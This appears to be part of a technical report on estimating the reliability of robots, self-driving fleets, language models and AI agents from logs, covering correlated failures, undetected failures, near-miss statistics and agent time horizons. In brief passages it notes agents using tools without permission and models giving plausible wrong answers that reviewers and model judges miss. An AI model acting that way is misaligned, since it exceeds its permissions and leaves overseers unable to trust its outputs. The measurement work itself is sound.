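For systems that rarely have to act, engineers often defend the assumption that failures are independent. The usual argument, as Salako and Zhao describe it, is that demands come far apart and the software and its surroundings return to a normal state in between. That may be true of a reactor's shutdown system. A delivery robot can restart its software between trips, but the rain, the map and the weaknesses of its neural network remain, so failures on successive trips may not be independent.

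Failures can be rare without being independent. In Salako and Zhao's model, if v stays at 0.9 while q shrinks, failures become rarer but still come in groups of ten on average. Only the groups become nearly independent of one another. The four companies' disengagement counts showed that real records differ in this respect.

When failures are rare, an operator can safely extend an hourly risk to a daily one without assuming independence. If the risk in each of the next 24 hours is 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is at most 0.024, however the hours are linked. Assuming independence gives 0.0237, so the risk can be only slightly higher if that assumption is false. The same worst-case sum doesn't help when failures are common. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that for four AI agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance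 that all four succeed is zero. Even when failures are rare, the operator still needs independence, or a good substitute, to estimate the hourly risk from the log.

### Fleets that fail together

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police were still investigating the cause the next day. The Next Web (2026) put the city's fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles. If 1,000 taxis each stopped independently once in 1,000 hours, about one would stop each hour, and 100 would almost never stop in the same evening. The 100 stops count as one event when estimating how often outages happen, though they also show how severe an outage can be.

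The rate of failures from a shared cause has to be estimated from calendar time, not from the total hours run by all the systems. If a hundred robots each run for ten hours without failure, they accumulate 1,000 robot-hours, and the 95% upper bound on each robot's rate of separate failures is 0.003 per hour. But a server fault that would stop them all had only ten hours in which to occur. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such faults is 0.3 per hour, so the lower bound on the probability that the next hour passes without one is only 0.74.

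Copies also share weaknesses that show up at different times. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). When cars run identical software, an operator can apply one car's record to the others, but a fault found in one is also a reason to doubt the rest.

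Copies of one model tend to fail together, which limits the value of using one copy to check another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent handed work to a second. When the agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. They failed together on 36% of all missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. Using a different model for the second agent made their failures less correlated, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no further benefit.

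Even different components can fail from the same cause. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car that brakes for pedestrians has a 0.000011 chance of failing to detect one if its three sensors fail independently. If one in twenty of the best sensor's misses had a cause that also made another sensor miss, the risk would be more than five times as high. They suggest training the sensors' software on separate data, and warn that it is hard to estimate how strongly the components' failures are linked because failures are rare.

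### Counting independent episodes

An operator can reduce these problems by counting episodes instead of individual failures. An episode might include all failures with the same cause on the same day, as long as the operator sets this rule before reading the log. Suppose the earlier robot's ten failures came from four bad days. Counting them as ten independent failures at a constant rate gives a lower bound of 0.983 on the probability that the robot runs the next hour without failure. Counting them as four episodes gives 0.991, if a new episode is equally likely to begin in any hour.

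The operator can choose the block length by starting with single trips, then grouping the log by day and by week to see whether the uncertainty keeps growing. If it stops growing at days, day-long blocks are probably long enough. The operator can also compare the variance of the counts with their mean, as in the correction for disengagements. Neither check works on a log without failures, but more frequent events, such as emergency braking or remote takeovers, may show how long trouble usually lasts.

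An operator can directly measure shared failures in a system that contains several models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test that runs separately written programs on the same million inputs and compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. It is safer to treat copies of one model as a single source of evidence until such a test shows otherwise.

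The operator can also learn more from the same 1,000 hours of operation by spreading them over more days. If conditions that last all day determine whether the robot fails, running it for two hours on each of 500 days gives 500 stretches instead of 40. With no failures, the upper bound on the chance of a bad stretch falls from 7% to 0.6%.

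## Whether the record shows every failure

Spreading the robot's hours over more days helps only if its log is correct in showing zero failures. A stranded robot is hard to overlook, because somebody has to fetch it. But the robot could scrape a parked car without its sensors registering the contact, and the car's owner might never find out what caused the damage.

*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) sorts software failures by who notices them. The system detects and reports a signalled failure. The user notices an unhandled failure, such as a program suddenly closing, but the system does not. The system detects and corrects a self-healed failure before the user notices anything. Neither the system nor an ordinary user notices a silent failure, such as a flight simulator modelling flight conditions slightly wrongly. Customer complaints can add unhandled failures to an automatic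 log, but silent failures remain unrecorded until someone checks independently.

Some failures disable the check that should catch them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment with defects planted in the checks of a benchmark for AI agents. One faulty check suppressed its own error, and the test suite recorded the case as "not applicable" instead of a violation. Similarly, a collision that cut the power to the robot's recorder would leave an unexplained gap in the log. The cautious choice is to count such a gap as a failure, which for one gap raises the bound on the robot's failure rate from 0.0030 to 0.0047 per hour.

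### Dividing by the chance of detection

Suppose each failure has a probability d of entering the log, independently of the others. Failures that happen at a rate λ then produce log entries at a rate dλ, and the chance of an empty log after T hours is exp(−dλT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

λ = 2.996/(dT)

which is the earlier bound divided by d.

| Chance d that the log shows a failure | Bound on failures per hour | Next hour without failure, at least |
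|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.0033 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.970 |
| unknown | none | no guarantee |

If d could be anything, the log is compatible with a robot that scrapes a car every hour and never records it. A flat prior doesn't help, because if the operator gives equal weight to every d between 0 and 1 and to every failure rate, the weights after 1,000 clean hours add up to infinity and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

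The log still supports a 0.997 chance that the next hour will pass without a *recorded* failure. This makes the problem hard to discover. An operator who checks old forecasts against new logs will find the forecasts accurate even if d is 0.1, because the new logs miss the same kinds of failure.

Police records of road crashes show how low d can be. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a French study that linked records of 59,714 casualties and found that the police had reported 37.7% of them. In New Zealand, police records covered fewer than two-thirds of vehicle occupants hospitalized after crashes, and the share varied with age and injury severity. Researchers could measure these shares because hospitals kept a separate record.

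When d varies between kinds of failure, the safe correction uses the smallest d. If the robot registers 99% of hard collisions but only 10% of scrapes, the bound is 0.030 per hour, because all its failures might be scrapes. The operator can tighten this bound only with a separate argument that scrapes are rare.

Staff can measure d by staging failures. If they stage 20 collisions and the log shows all of them, d is at least 0.83 with 97.5% confidence. If the failure rate is also bounded with 97.5% confidence, both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The rate is then at most 0.0044 failures per hour, which gives a 0.996 chance of no failure in the next hour. This result covers only the kinds of collision that staff thought to stage.

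Reviewing video covers more kinds of failure but takes much longer. If a reviewer watches 100 randomly chosen hours and finds no missed failures, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.030 per hour. Lowering that upper limit to 0.003 per hour would require watching all 1,000 hours.

### What a usable log holds

| Entry in the log | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Definition of a failure, with the date of the decision | Show that nobody changed it after seeing the data |
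| Exposure, including hours when the recorder was off | Calculate a rate; if the recorder was off for 200 of the 1,000 hours, the bound rises to 0.0037 |
| Software and map versions | Separate the hours before an update from those after it |
| Weather, light and type of route | Estimate the risk at night or on ice separately |
| Sensor inputs around each decision | Let a reviewer judge the outcome later |
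| Human takeovers and emergency braking | Find the outcomes that an intervention may have changed |
| Who or what judged each outcome | Estimate d, and notice when a person or a model starts judging differently |

Pan and colleagues would add to the record the severity of each failure and the repair that followed, so that engineers can compare the failure rate before and after the repair. They accept that an operator may have to protect sensitive content, as long as enough of the history remains to reconstruct the event.

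Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that logging everything may not be practical. But they point to a large US trial of connected cars, which recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later watched the recordings and added details such as road shape, lighting and weather.

The choice of entries also affects who can check the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator usually has the fullest data and may also have a stake in the result. They don't treat an operator's analysis as invalid for this reason, since outsiders often lack the mileage data to do their own. They ask operators to disclose their definitions, data access and assumptions, and they favour independent replication where feasible.

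### Incident reports without exposure

The crash reports that US regulators collect from self-driving companies are not adjusted for mileage, so they give crash counts rather than crash rates. Lin and colleagues also note that first reports can be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe one crash, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened to their vehicles.

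*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that exposure figures are available for only a few operators. It therefore compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven vehicles, which doesn't require mileage data. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of one group's crashes, that group may still not have more of them per mile, because the share also rises when other crashes become rarer.

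Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing mileage, but only for companies that publish their totals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines the federal crash reports with mileage totals that Waymo has announced, interpolated to the same dates.

A fair comparison also requires crashes to be detected at similar rates for self-driving cars and human drivers. Self-driving companies must report crashes far too minor to involve the police, while police records miss many human crashes. If the police record 60% of human crashes, a recorded rate of 3 per million miles means a true rate of 5. According to the same pricing paper, an early comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles corrected for underreporting, which would otherwise have made the human drivers look safer than they were.

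For incident descriptions that come without exposure, Pan and colleagues recommend using them to classify causes and not calculating a rate.

### Judging what an intervention prevented

Even a complete log can leave it unclear whether a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad describe how to judge the decisions of a car's safety monitor, which checks each trajectory the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. An intervention is correct if following the proposed trajectory would have broken a safety condition that engineers set in advance.

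If the monitor allows the proposal and nothing intervenes later, a reviewer can judge the decision from what happened next. If the monitor intervenes, the car brakes, and the future in which it didn't brake never happens. A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the missing future from data recorded before the intervention. These four entries come from an invented log in their paper:

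| Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's decision | Right decision | Basis of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | what followed | correct |
| 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | reconstruction | correct |
| 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | reconstruction | false alarm |
| 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | what followed | missed danger |

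In the second and third entries, the car would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds, but the right decisions differ. These three readings aren't enough to determine the right decision, so the log has to include the fuller sensor data.

Human takeovers hide failures in the same way. Suppose remote staff took control of the robot 40 times in its 1,000 hours, and it had no collisions. The 0.997 bound then applies to the robot and staff together, as long as the staff keep watching as closely. If one of the 40 takeovers prevented a collision, the robot alone has one failure and its bound for the next hour is 0.995. If ten did, the bound is 0.983. An operator who plans to have each employee watch twice as many robots needs to know how many of the takeovers prevented collisions.

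Emergency braking likewise hides failures of the driving software. This matters less if the robot keeps its braking system, because the forecast is for the robot and its brakes together.

To judge takeovers by its test drivers, Waymo has simulated the next few seconds of the drive as if the driver had not intervened (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). Whether the simulated car crashes depends partly on how other people would have reacted. Waymo models both a single typical reaction and a range of reactions, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The company warned that later models might give different outcomes for the same event.

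Researchers can avoid this problem in a fully simulated world because they can replay runs there, which they can't do on a real street. Salako and Muhammad cite experiments that recorded a simulated controller's runs and then replayed them with its safety monitor switched on, showing what happened both with and without the monitor.

Reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the failures they are looking for. In another of the paper's examples, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed dangers. A reviewer who misjudged one decision in 10,000 would make about five errors. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about the verdicts out of their model.

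### A failure of unknown type

Some logs record that a monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad's main result concerns the effect of this omission. If the log contains no failures, the omission has no effect, because the chance of a log with no failures depends only on the total probability of failure.

The first failure lowers the confidence that a clean record has built up. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident before operation that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. A long record without failures then gives the assessor 95% confidence in a slightly weaker bound. After about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor fails once, and the assessor asks how many more correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

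| What the conservative analysis uses | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Number of failures only | about 10¹⁰ |
| Type of failure, with each type's probability at least 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| Type of failure, with no minimum for each type | no number is enough |

For a monitor that makes ten decisions a second, the first two answers are about 280,000 hours and 280 million hours. An assessor who ignores the types may therefore declare confidence restored a thousand times too early, or declare it restored when, under the assessor's stated beliefs, it can't recover at all.

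The cause is easier to see with a robot that can be only one of two kinds. A good one fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and a bad one once in 1,000. The assessor starts out 90% sure that this robot is good, and is 96% sure after 1,000 failure-free hours. Then the robot hits a bicycle. In an analysis that counts only failures, confidence drops to 69%, because a bad robot is ten times as likely to fail in any given hour. Another 2,600 failure-free hours restore confidence to 96%.

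Now suppose that a bad robot's failures are all collisions, while 999 in 1,000 of a good robot's failures are stranded deliveries. A bad robot is then 10,000 times as likely as a good one to have a collision. After a collision, confidence drops to 0.2% and takes 10,200 clean hours to recover. If good robots never collide, the collision proves that this robot is bad, and no later record can change that.

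An assessor using conservative inference must assume the least favourable split between types of failure unless they can rule it out. Even a tiny minimum for each type makes a great difference, so the assessor benefits from evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way. The exact size of the minimum matters much less. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the further evidence needed by only about 60%. Salako and Muhammad give the US trial of connected cars as an example of where to find evidence of both types, since its analysts classified false alerts and missed alerts separately.

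The forecast for the robot's next hour depends less on all this. Just after the collision, that forecast is 0.9996 if the assessor ignores the type and 0.9990 if the assessor uses it. Ignoring the type still understates the risk by more than half.

For logs that don't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad propose the safe rule of calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, one of each, and two missed dangers. For any given prior, the analysis that ignores types produces a weighted average of these results, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them and will often be higher. The rule is far more demanding than recording the type at the time, because without a justified minimum for each type, it leaves the assessor with no confidence at all after a single failure.

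### Estimating collisions from near misses

An operator whose log contains no failures might count near misses instead. Engineers often define these by the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their course and speed. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that such counts alone don't show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of very rare events from similar but less rare ones, can link near misses to the probability of a crash.

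In the version called peaks over threshold, the analyst keeps only encounters in which the time to collision fell below some threshold u, such as one second. The analyst then fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below the threshold each encounter went. The chance that one of these encounters reaches zero, which is a collision, is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale, in seconds, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches 0, the formula tends to exp(−u/σ). If ξ is negative enough, the curve ends before it reaches zero seconds and the estimated chance of a collision is zero.

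Suppose the robot had 200 encounters below one second in its 1,000 hours, and σ is 0.2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Expected collisions per 1,000 hours | Next hour without collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.9987 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.9965 |

With 200 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so it could include the values of ξ in the last three rows. The clean log helps a little to rule out the last row, since a clean log would have only a 3% chance at that row's rate. None of these figures covers stranded deliveries.

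Comparisons with real crashes show how much the result can vary. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, used 11 hours of video from three junctions in Surrey, Canada, to estimate rear-end crashes. At one junction, their methods gave these results:

| Method | Crashes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
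| Crash records | 3.3 | 1.6 to 6.1 |
| Lognormal curve for ordinary conflicts | 3.5 | 0 to 38 |
| Normal curve for ordinary conflicts | 3.7 | 0 to 279 |
| Gamma curve for ordinary conflicts | 131 | 3 to 578 |
| Threshold from quantile regression | 199 | 47 to 648 |
| Threshold chosen from plots | 357 | 25 to 1,268 |

The first three estimates come from models that describe ordinary and extreme conflicts together and estimate the threshold from the data. Yue and colleagues prefer the lognormal version, which also fitted the near misses best. But the gamma version, which fitted second best, overestimated the crashes about fortyfold. The normal version fitted much worse, yet its estimate was close to the true figure. A good fit to near misses is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the crash estimate. Yue and colleagues could check their estimates against crash records, but the robot's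 operator has no such records.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds with a machine-learned model of how people drive, and estimated crash rates from the simulated near misses. When they made a separate estimate from each of five simulated hours and averaged them, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% interval for the actual crash rate. When they pooled the hours before estimating, the results for three of the five junctions did.

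This is a weak test, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes in three years and the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. As printed, the formula also applies the crash risk of a single near miss to a whole observation period, however many near misses it contained, which would make the estimates too low. The simulator's own crashes were not a usable substitute. At one junction they implied 47,304 crashes a year, when the actual rate was 2.67.

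Analysts can avoid choosing a threshold by taking the closest encounter in each short block of time. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) applies this method to trajectories recorded by automated vehicles at 28 sites along a Miami boulevard, and includes near misses with kerbs as well as other vehicles. However, it defines crash risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a critical value, so its estimates still depend on a chosen limit. The block method also discards all but the closest encounter in each block.

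Another weakness of the robot's near-miss data is that its software can calculate a time to collision only for objects it has detected. The robot may be most likely to hit a person it never detects, and a near miss with that person would not appear in its log. A fixed camera at a busy crossing could record these near misses, along with any collisions the robot failed to register.

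## Language models and AI agents

Unlike the delivery robot, which does one job for one operator, a large language model writes code for one customer and summarises contracts for another, and its provider may replace it several times a year. A single failure rate calculated across all of this use may be inaccurate for every user.

### The next n tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without failure. The tasks must be drawn independently from a stated operational profile, and one task may take several prompts. The paper's method is called HIP-LLM.

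For a single kind of task, the simplest calculation is the flat-prior forecast for demands. If all N recorded tasks succeeded, the probability that the next n will succeed is (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). After 100 successes, the forecast for the next 10 tasks is 101/111, or 0.91. If one of the 100 tasks had failed, the forecast would be 0.83.

HIP-LLM extends this to many kinds of task by dividing the model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one domain don't affect estimates in another. Within a domain they do, because the subdomains share an expected success rate μ and a number ν that sets how strongly the estimates are pulled towards it. For given μ and ν, the average estimate after C successes in N tasks is

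(C + μν)/(N + ν)

Suppose a model solved 16 of 20 C++ tasks, and its results in other programming languages suggest μ = 0.9 and ν = 50. The estimate for C++ is then 0.87 instead of 0.80.

An assessor rarely knows exactly which prior to choose, so HIP-LLM accepts ranges for μ and ν and reports the lowest and highest estimates. If μ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and ν is between 30 and 100, the C++ estimate is between 0.80 and 0.88. With 1,600 successes in 2,000 tasks, the estimate would be between 0.800 and 0.805, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

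Ranges can also include values the assessor did not intend. In one of the paper's examples, the prior mean of μ is a/(a + b), with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that these ranges express a belief in a success rate of 0.8 to 0.9, but a = 8 and b = 4 give a mean of 0.67.

One paper tested four models on two coding and two reading-comprehension benchmarks and weighted each benchmark by its number of tasks. It reports probabilities of success on the next task between 0.80 and 0.87, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o second. However, its published accuracies and weights give 0.68 to 0.81, with GPT-4o last. Even at 0.81, a model has a 12% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

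A simulation with a known success rate of 0.586 compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods. With 100 to 1,000 tasks per subdomain, every method came within 0.017 of the true rate. When the assessor knew the true operational profile, a flat prior without a hierarchy was off by 0.008 and HIP-LLM by 0.004 to 0.012, depending on its prior. With ten times as much data, HIP-LLM's published medians for the same profile lie outside its 90% interval, so some of those figures must be wrong. The experiments illustrate how the method works, but they don't show that it forecasts better than the simple formula.

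The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. To test this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked 300 questions in one continuous conversation, then recalculated the results with a success rate of up to 0.945 on those questions instead of 0.915. The estimates shifted smoothly, but changing the success rate doesn't test what happens when one wrong answer makes another more likely. The researchers exclude long conversations and agents (systems that use a model to plan and carry out a series of actions) from the method's scope.

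### Reliability for a particular user

Xingyu Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argued in November 2026 that a model's reliability can only be stated for a specified group of users and pattern of use, not as a permanent score for the model. On benchmarks, for example, GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages but only 55% of multiple-choice questions from school reading tests. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two kinds of question. The forecasts below treat these scores as the true success rates.

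| Share of school-test questions | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next 10 tasks | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

The two models are almost equally reliable for the first user, but for the second, Sonnet 4.5 is nearly 40 times as likely to complete ten tasks without an error.

Zhao lists ten modelling questions that an assessor has to settle. Several, such as where a task ends, are harder for language models than for the robot. A conversation about a disputed bill may end with an answer, a transfer to staff, the customer giving up, or a limit on the number of turns. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 conversations end with wrong advice, 60 with a transfer and 35 with the customer giving up. The failure rate is 0.5% if only wrong advice counts as failure, and 10% if transfers and customers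 giving up also count.

Outcomes also differ in severity. An awkward phrase and false information about a bill are both flaws in an answer, but a company may want to forecast only the second. It can still use a yes-or-no definition of failure if it states which outcomes count. The definition matters even for code, which a computer can test. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allowed three attempts instead of one, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on 257 programming tasks rose from 47.1% to 49.4%.

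Rewording a request can change the outcome even if the meaning stays the same. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. An assessor who tests one wording of each request can miss most of the risk. Suppose a service fails on 0.1% of requests in the usual format and 30% of requests in an unusual one. If 2% of users choose the unusual format, the overall failure rate is 0.7%, seven times what the usual format suggests. To correct this, the assessor needs to know how often real users choose each wording, which a list of paraphrases doesn't provide.

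In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its later input. Separate conversations can also share a faulty document or a server. Zhao recommends logging the order and boundaries of conversations, and anything they share, so that analysts can model the resulting dependence.

### Long logs and unreliable judges

A popular service collects evidence much faster than a robot. At a million conversations a day, it takes about four minutes to record the 3,000 failure-free conversations needed to claim a 0.999 chance that the next one will go well. To claim the same chance that a user's next 100 conversations will all go well, the service needs about 300,000 failure-free conversations from the same pattern of use, or roughly seven hours of traffic. The provider can therefore have this evidence before it changes the model, whereas a single robot would need decades to collect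 it.

Few companies can have people read a million conversations a day, so another language model often has to judge them. Zhao notes that such judges can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from their own model. Human reviewers make mistakes too. He cites a comparison of several model families in which versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of those errors, especially on hard questions. Changing the model may therefore affect how easy failures are to detect as well as how often they happen.

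Suppose that 1% of conversations fail, and that a judge catches 80% of the failures but also flags 2% of the good conversations. It flags 2.8% of all conversations, and fewer than a third of those are real failures. An assessor who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

But if the assessor knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Another million conversations would barely narrow that range. Checking the judge on about 3,000 conversations that experts have found acceptable would measure its false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. To narrow the range further, the company should spend its next hours of expert time auditing the judge.

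Zhao adds that agreement between several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. The people who rate the answers may also want different things from the people who use the service.

### How success falls with task length

An agent's tasks may take a person from a few seconds to many hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that it has also timed people doing. An agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time.

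Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of the results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its probability of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of independent steps and one failed step ruined the whole task.

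The formula gives an 80% horizon of about a third of T₅₀ and a 99% horizon of about 1.4% of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The formula gives 19 minutes for that horizon and 51 seconds for the 99% horizon. T₅₀ was doubling every seven months, so under the formula the 99% horizon would take more than three and a half years to reach 59 minutes.

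Because t is human task time, an operator can't use the formula directly to forecast an agent's next hour of running time. If an agent has a T₅₀ of ten hours and works ten times as fast as a person, it does ten hours of human work in one hour, so its chance of success is 50%. An operator who took t to mean running time would expect 93%.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant failure rate after another analyst had fitted a more flexible Weibull survival curve, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with task length if k is below 1. Estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people, so people's success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks.

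METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matched the data slightly better than the Weibull. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a T₅₀ of ten hours. For the log-logistic curve, the 80% horizon is set to a quarter of T₅₀, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Ten half-hour tasks, all successful | One 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 71% | 6% |
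| Log-logistic | 2.5 hours | 6.1 minutes | 61% | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 32% | 20% |

The curves are constructed to agree at ten hours, and they differ most at the high success rates that operators want. In the fits that Ord compares, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of that from the log-logistic curve, and he calls the true value "deeply uncertain". An operator whose agent does half-hour tasks should therefore count its failures on those tasks instead of extrapolating from T₅₀.

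### What repeated runs show

A falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works through a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half of all tasks and 100 hours for the other half. The agent would fail 25% of one-hour tasks. If the tasks it could complete at a length of ten hours were an hour longer, it would fail only 0.7% of them, because nearly all of them are of the easier kind.

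Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same horizon curve could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. This holds for any log-logistic curve with a slope of at most 1 and any Weibull curve with k of at most 1.

Repeating the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 62%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. These chances are equal for any mixture of constant failure rates if the runs are independent. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, the failure rate probably rises within tasks, provided that longer tasks behave like longer versions of the short ones and have the same mix of difficulty.

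The test found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's two public sets of repeated runs. In the older set, comparisons between runs started at different times suggested a rising failure rate for the five leading models. In the newer set, only five of the ten leading models had enough runs for this comparison, which suggested a rising rate for three of them. But when Ruiqi Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the results didn't suggest a rising rate for any of the ten.

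Errors that build up during a task could cause a rising failure rate. Another possible explanation is that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include the same task at different lengths.

Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis in which all runs of the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents therefore tend to be consistently good or bad at a particular task. If an agent has prepared the same weekly report 50 times without failure, the flat-prior forecast probability that the next one succeeds is 51/52, or 0.98. Provided the report and the agent stay the same, this is probably a better guide than the average for all tasks that take a person the same amount of time.

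*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, uses reliability as a working measure for comparing agents and does not propose a new formal definition. Pan and colleagues, who draw on that study, assess AI systems on consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. Consistency includes how often an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs of a task. An agent with a 90% success rate would succeed in all five of five runs 59% of the time if the runs were independent, but 90% of the time if it always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth. An agent that fails the same task every time is also consistent, so consistency scores can't replace a failure probability for the operator's own tasks.

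Pan and colleagues also want assessors to examine the whole run. They count a run as a failure if the agent uses a tool without permission, even if its answer is right. They also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to act and asks a person for help.

### Counting steps and responses

Other studies measure survival in units that appear in an agent's log, such as steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and records the step at which each first makes a claim, which ends its run. The hazard at a step is the share of agents reaching it that stop there. If 10 of 100 agents stop at the first step and 9 of the remaining 90 at the second, the hazard is 10% both times. Analysts record an agent that reaches step 20 as having lasted at least that long.

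An operator can use such hazards to update a forecast while the agent works. Once an agent has completed 15 steps, only the hazards of later steps matter. But runs of 20 steps provide no evidence about step 21, so the operator needs recorded runs as long as the ones they want to forecast.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a model generates to a given prompt before one is unsafe. If each response independently has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, the model has a 90% chance of giving at least 105 safe responses before an unsafe one.

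This chance is hard to estimate because it differs between prompts and is often so small that no practical number of samples would contain an unsafe response. Davidov and colleagues use conformal prediction to calculate a lower bound for each prompt. They also choose how to allocate a limited number of samples to make the bound as informative as possible. As with the aircraft monitor, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration.

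This bound applies to repeated responses to one prompt, and the risk can be very different when many users send different prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts produce an unsafe response one time in ten and the rest never do. If a company picks one of these prompts at random and sends it 100 times, the chance that every response is safe is 99%. If a public chatbot answers 100 different prompts once each, the chance is about 90%, because the series is much more likely to include a prompt that can produce an unsafe response.

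### Outages and unannounced model changes

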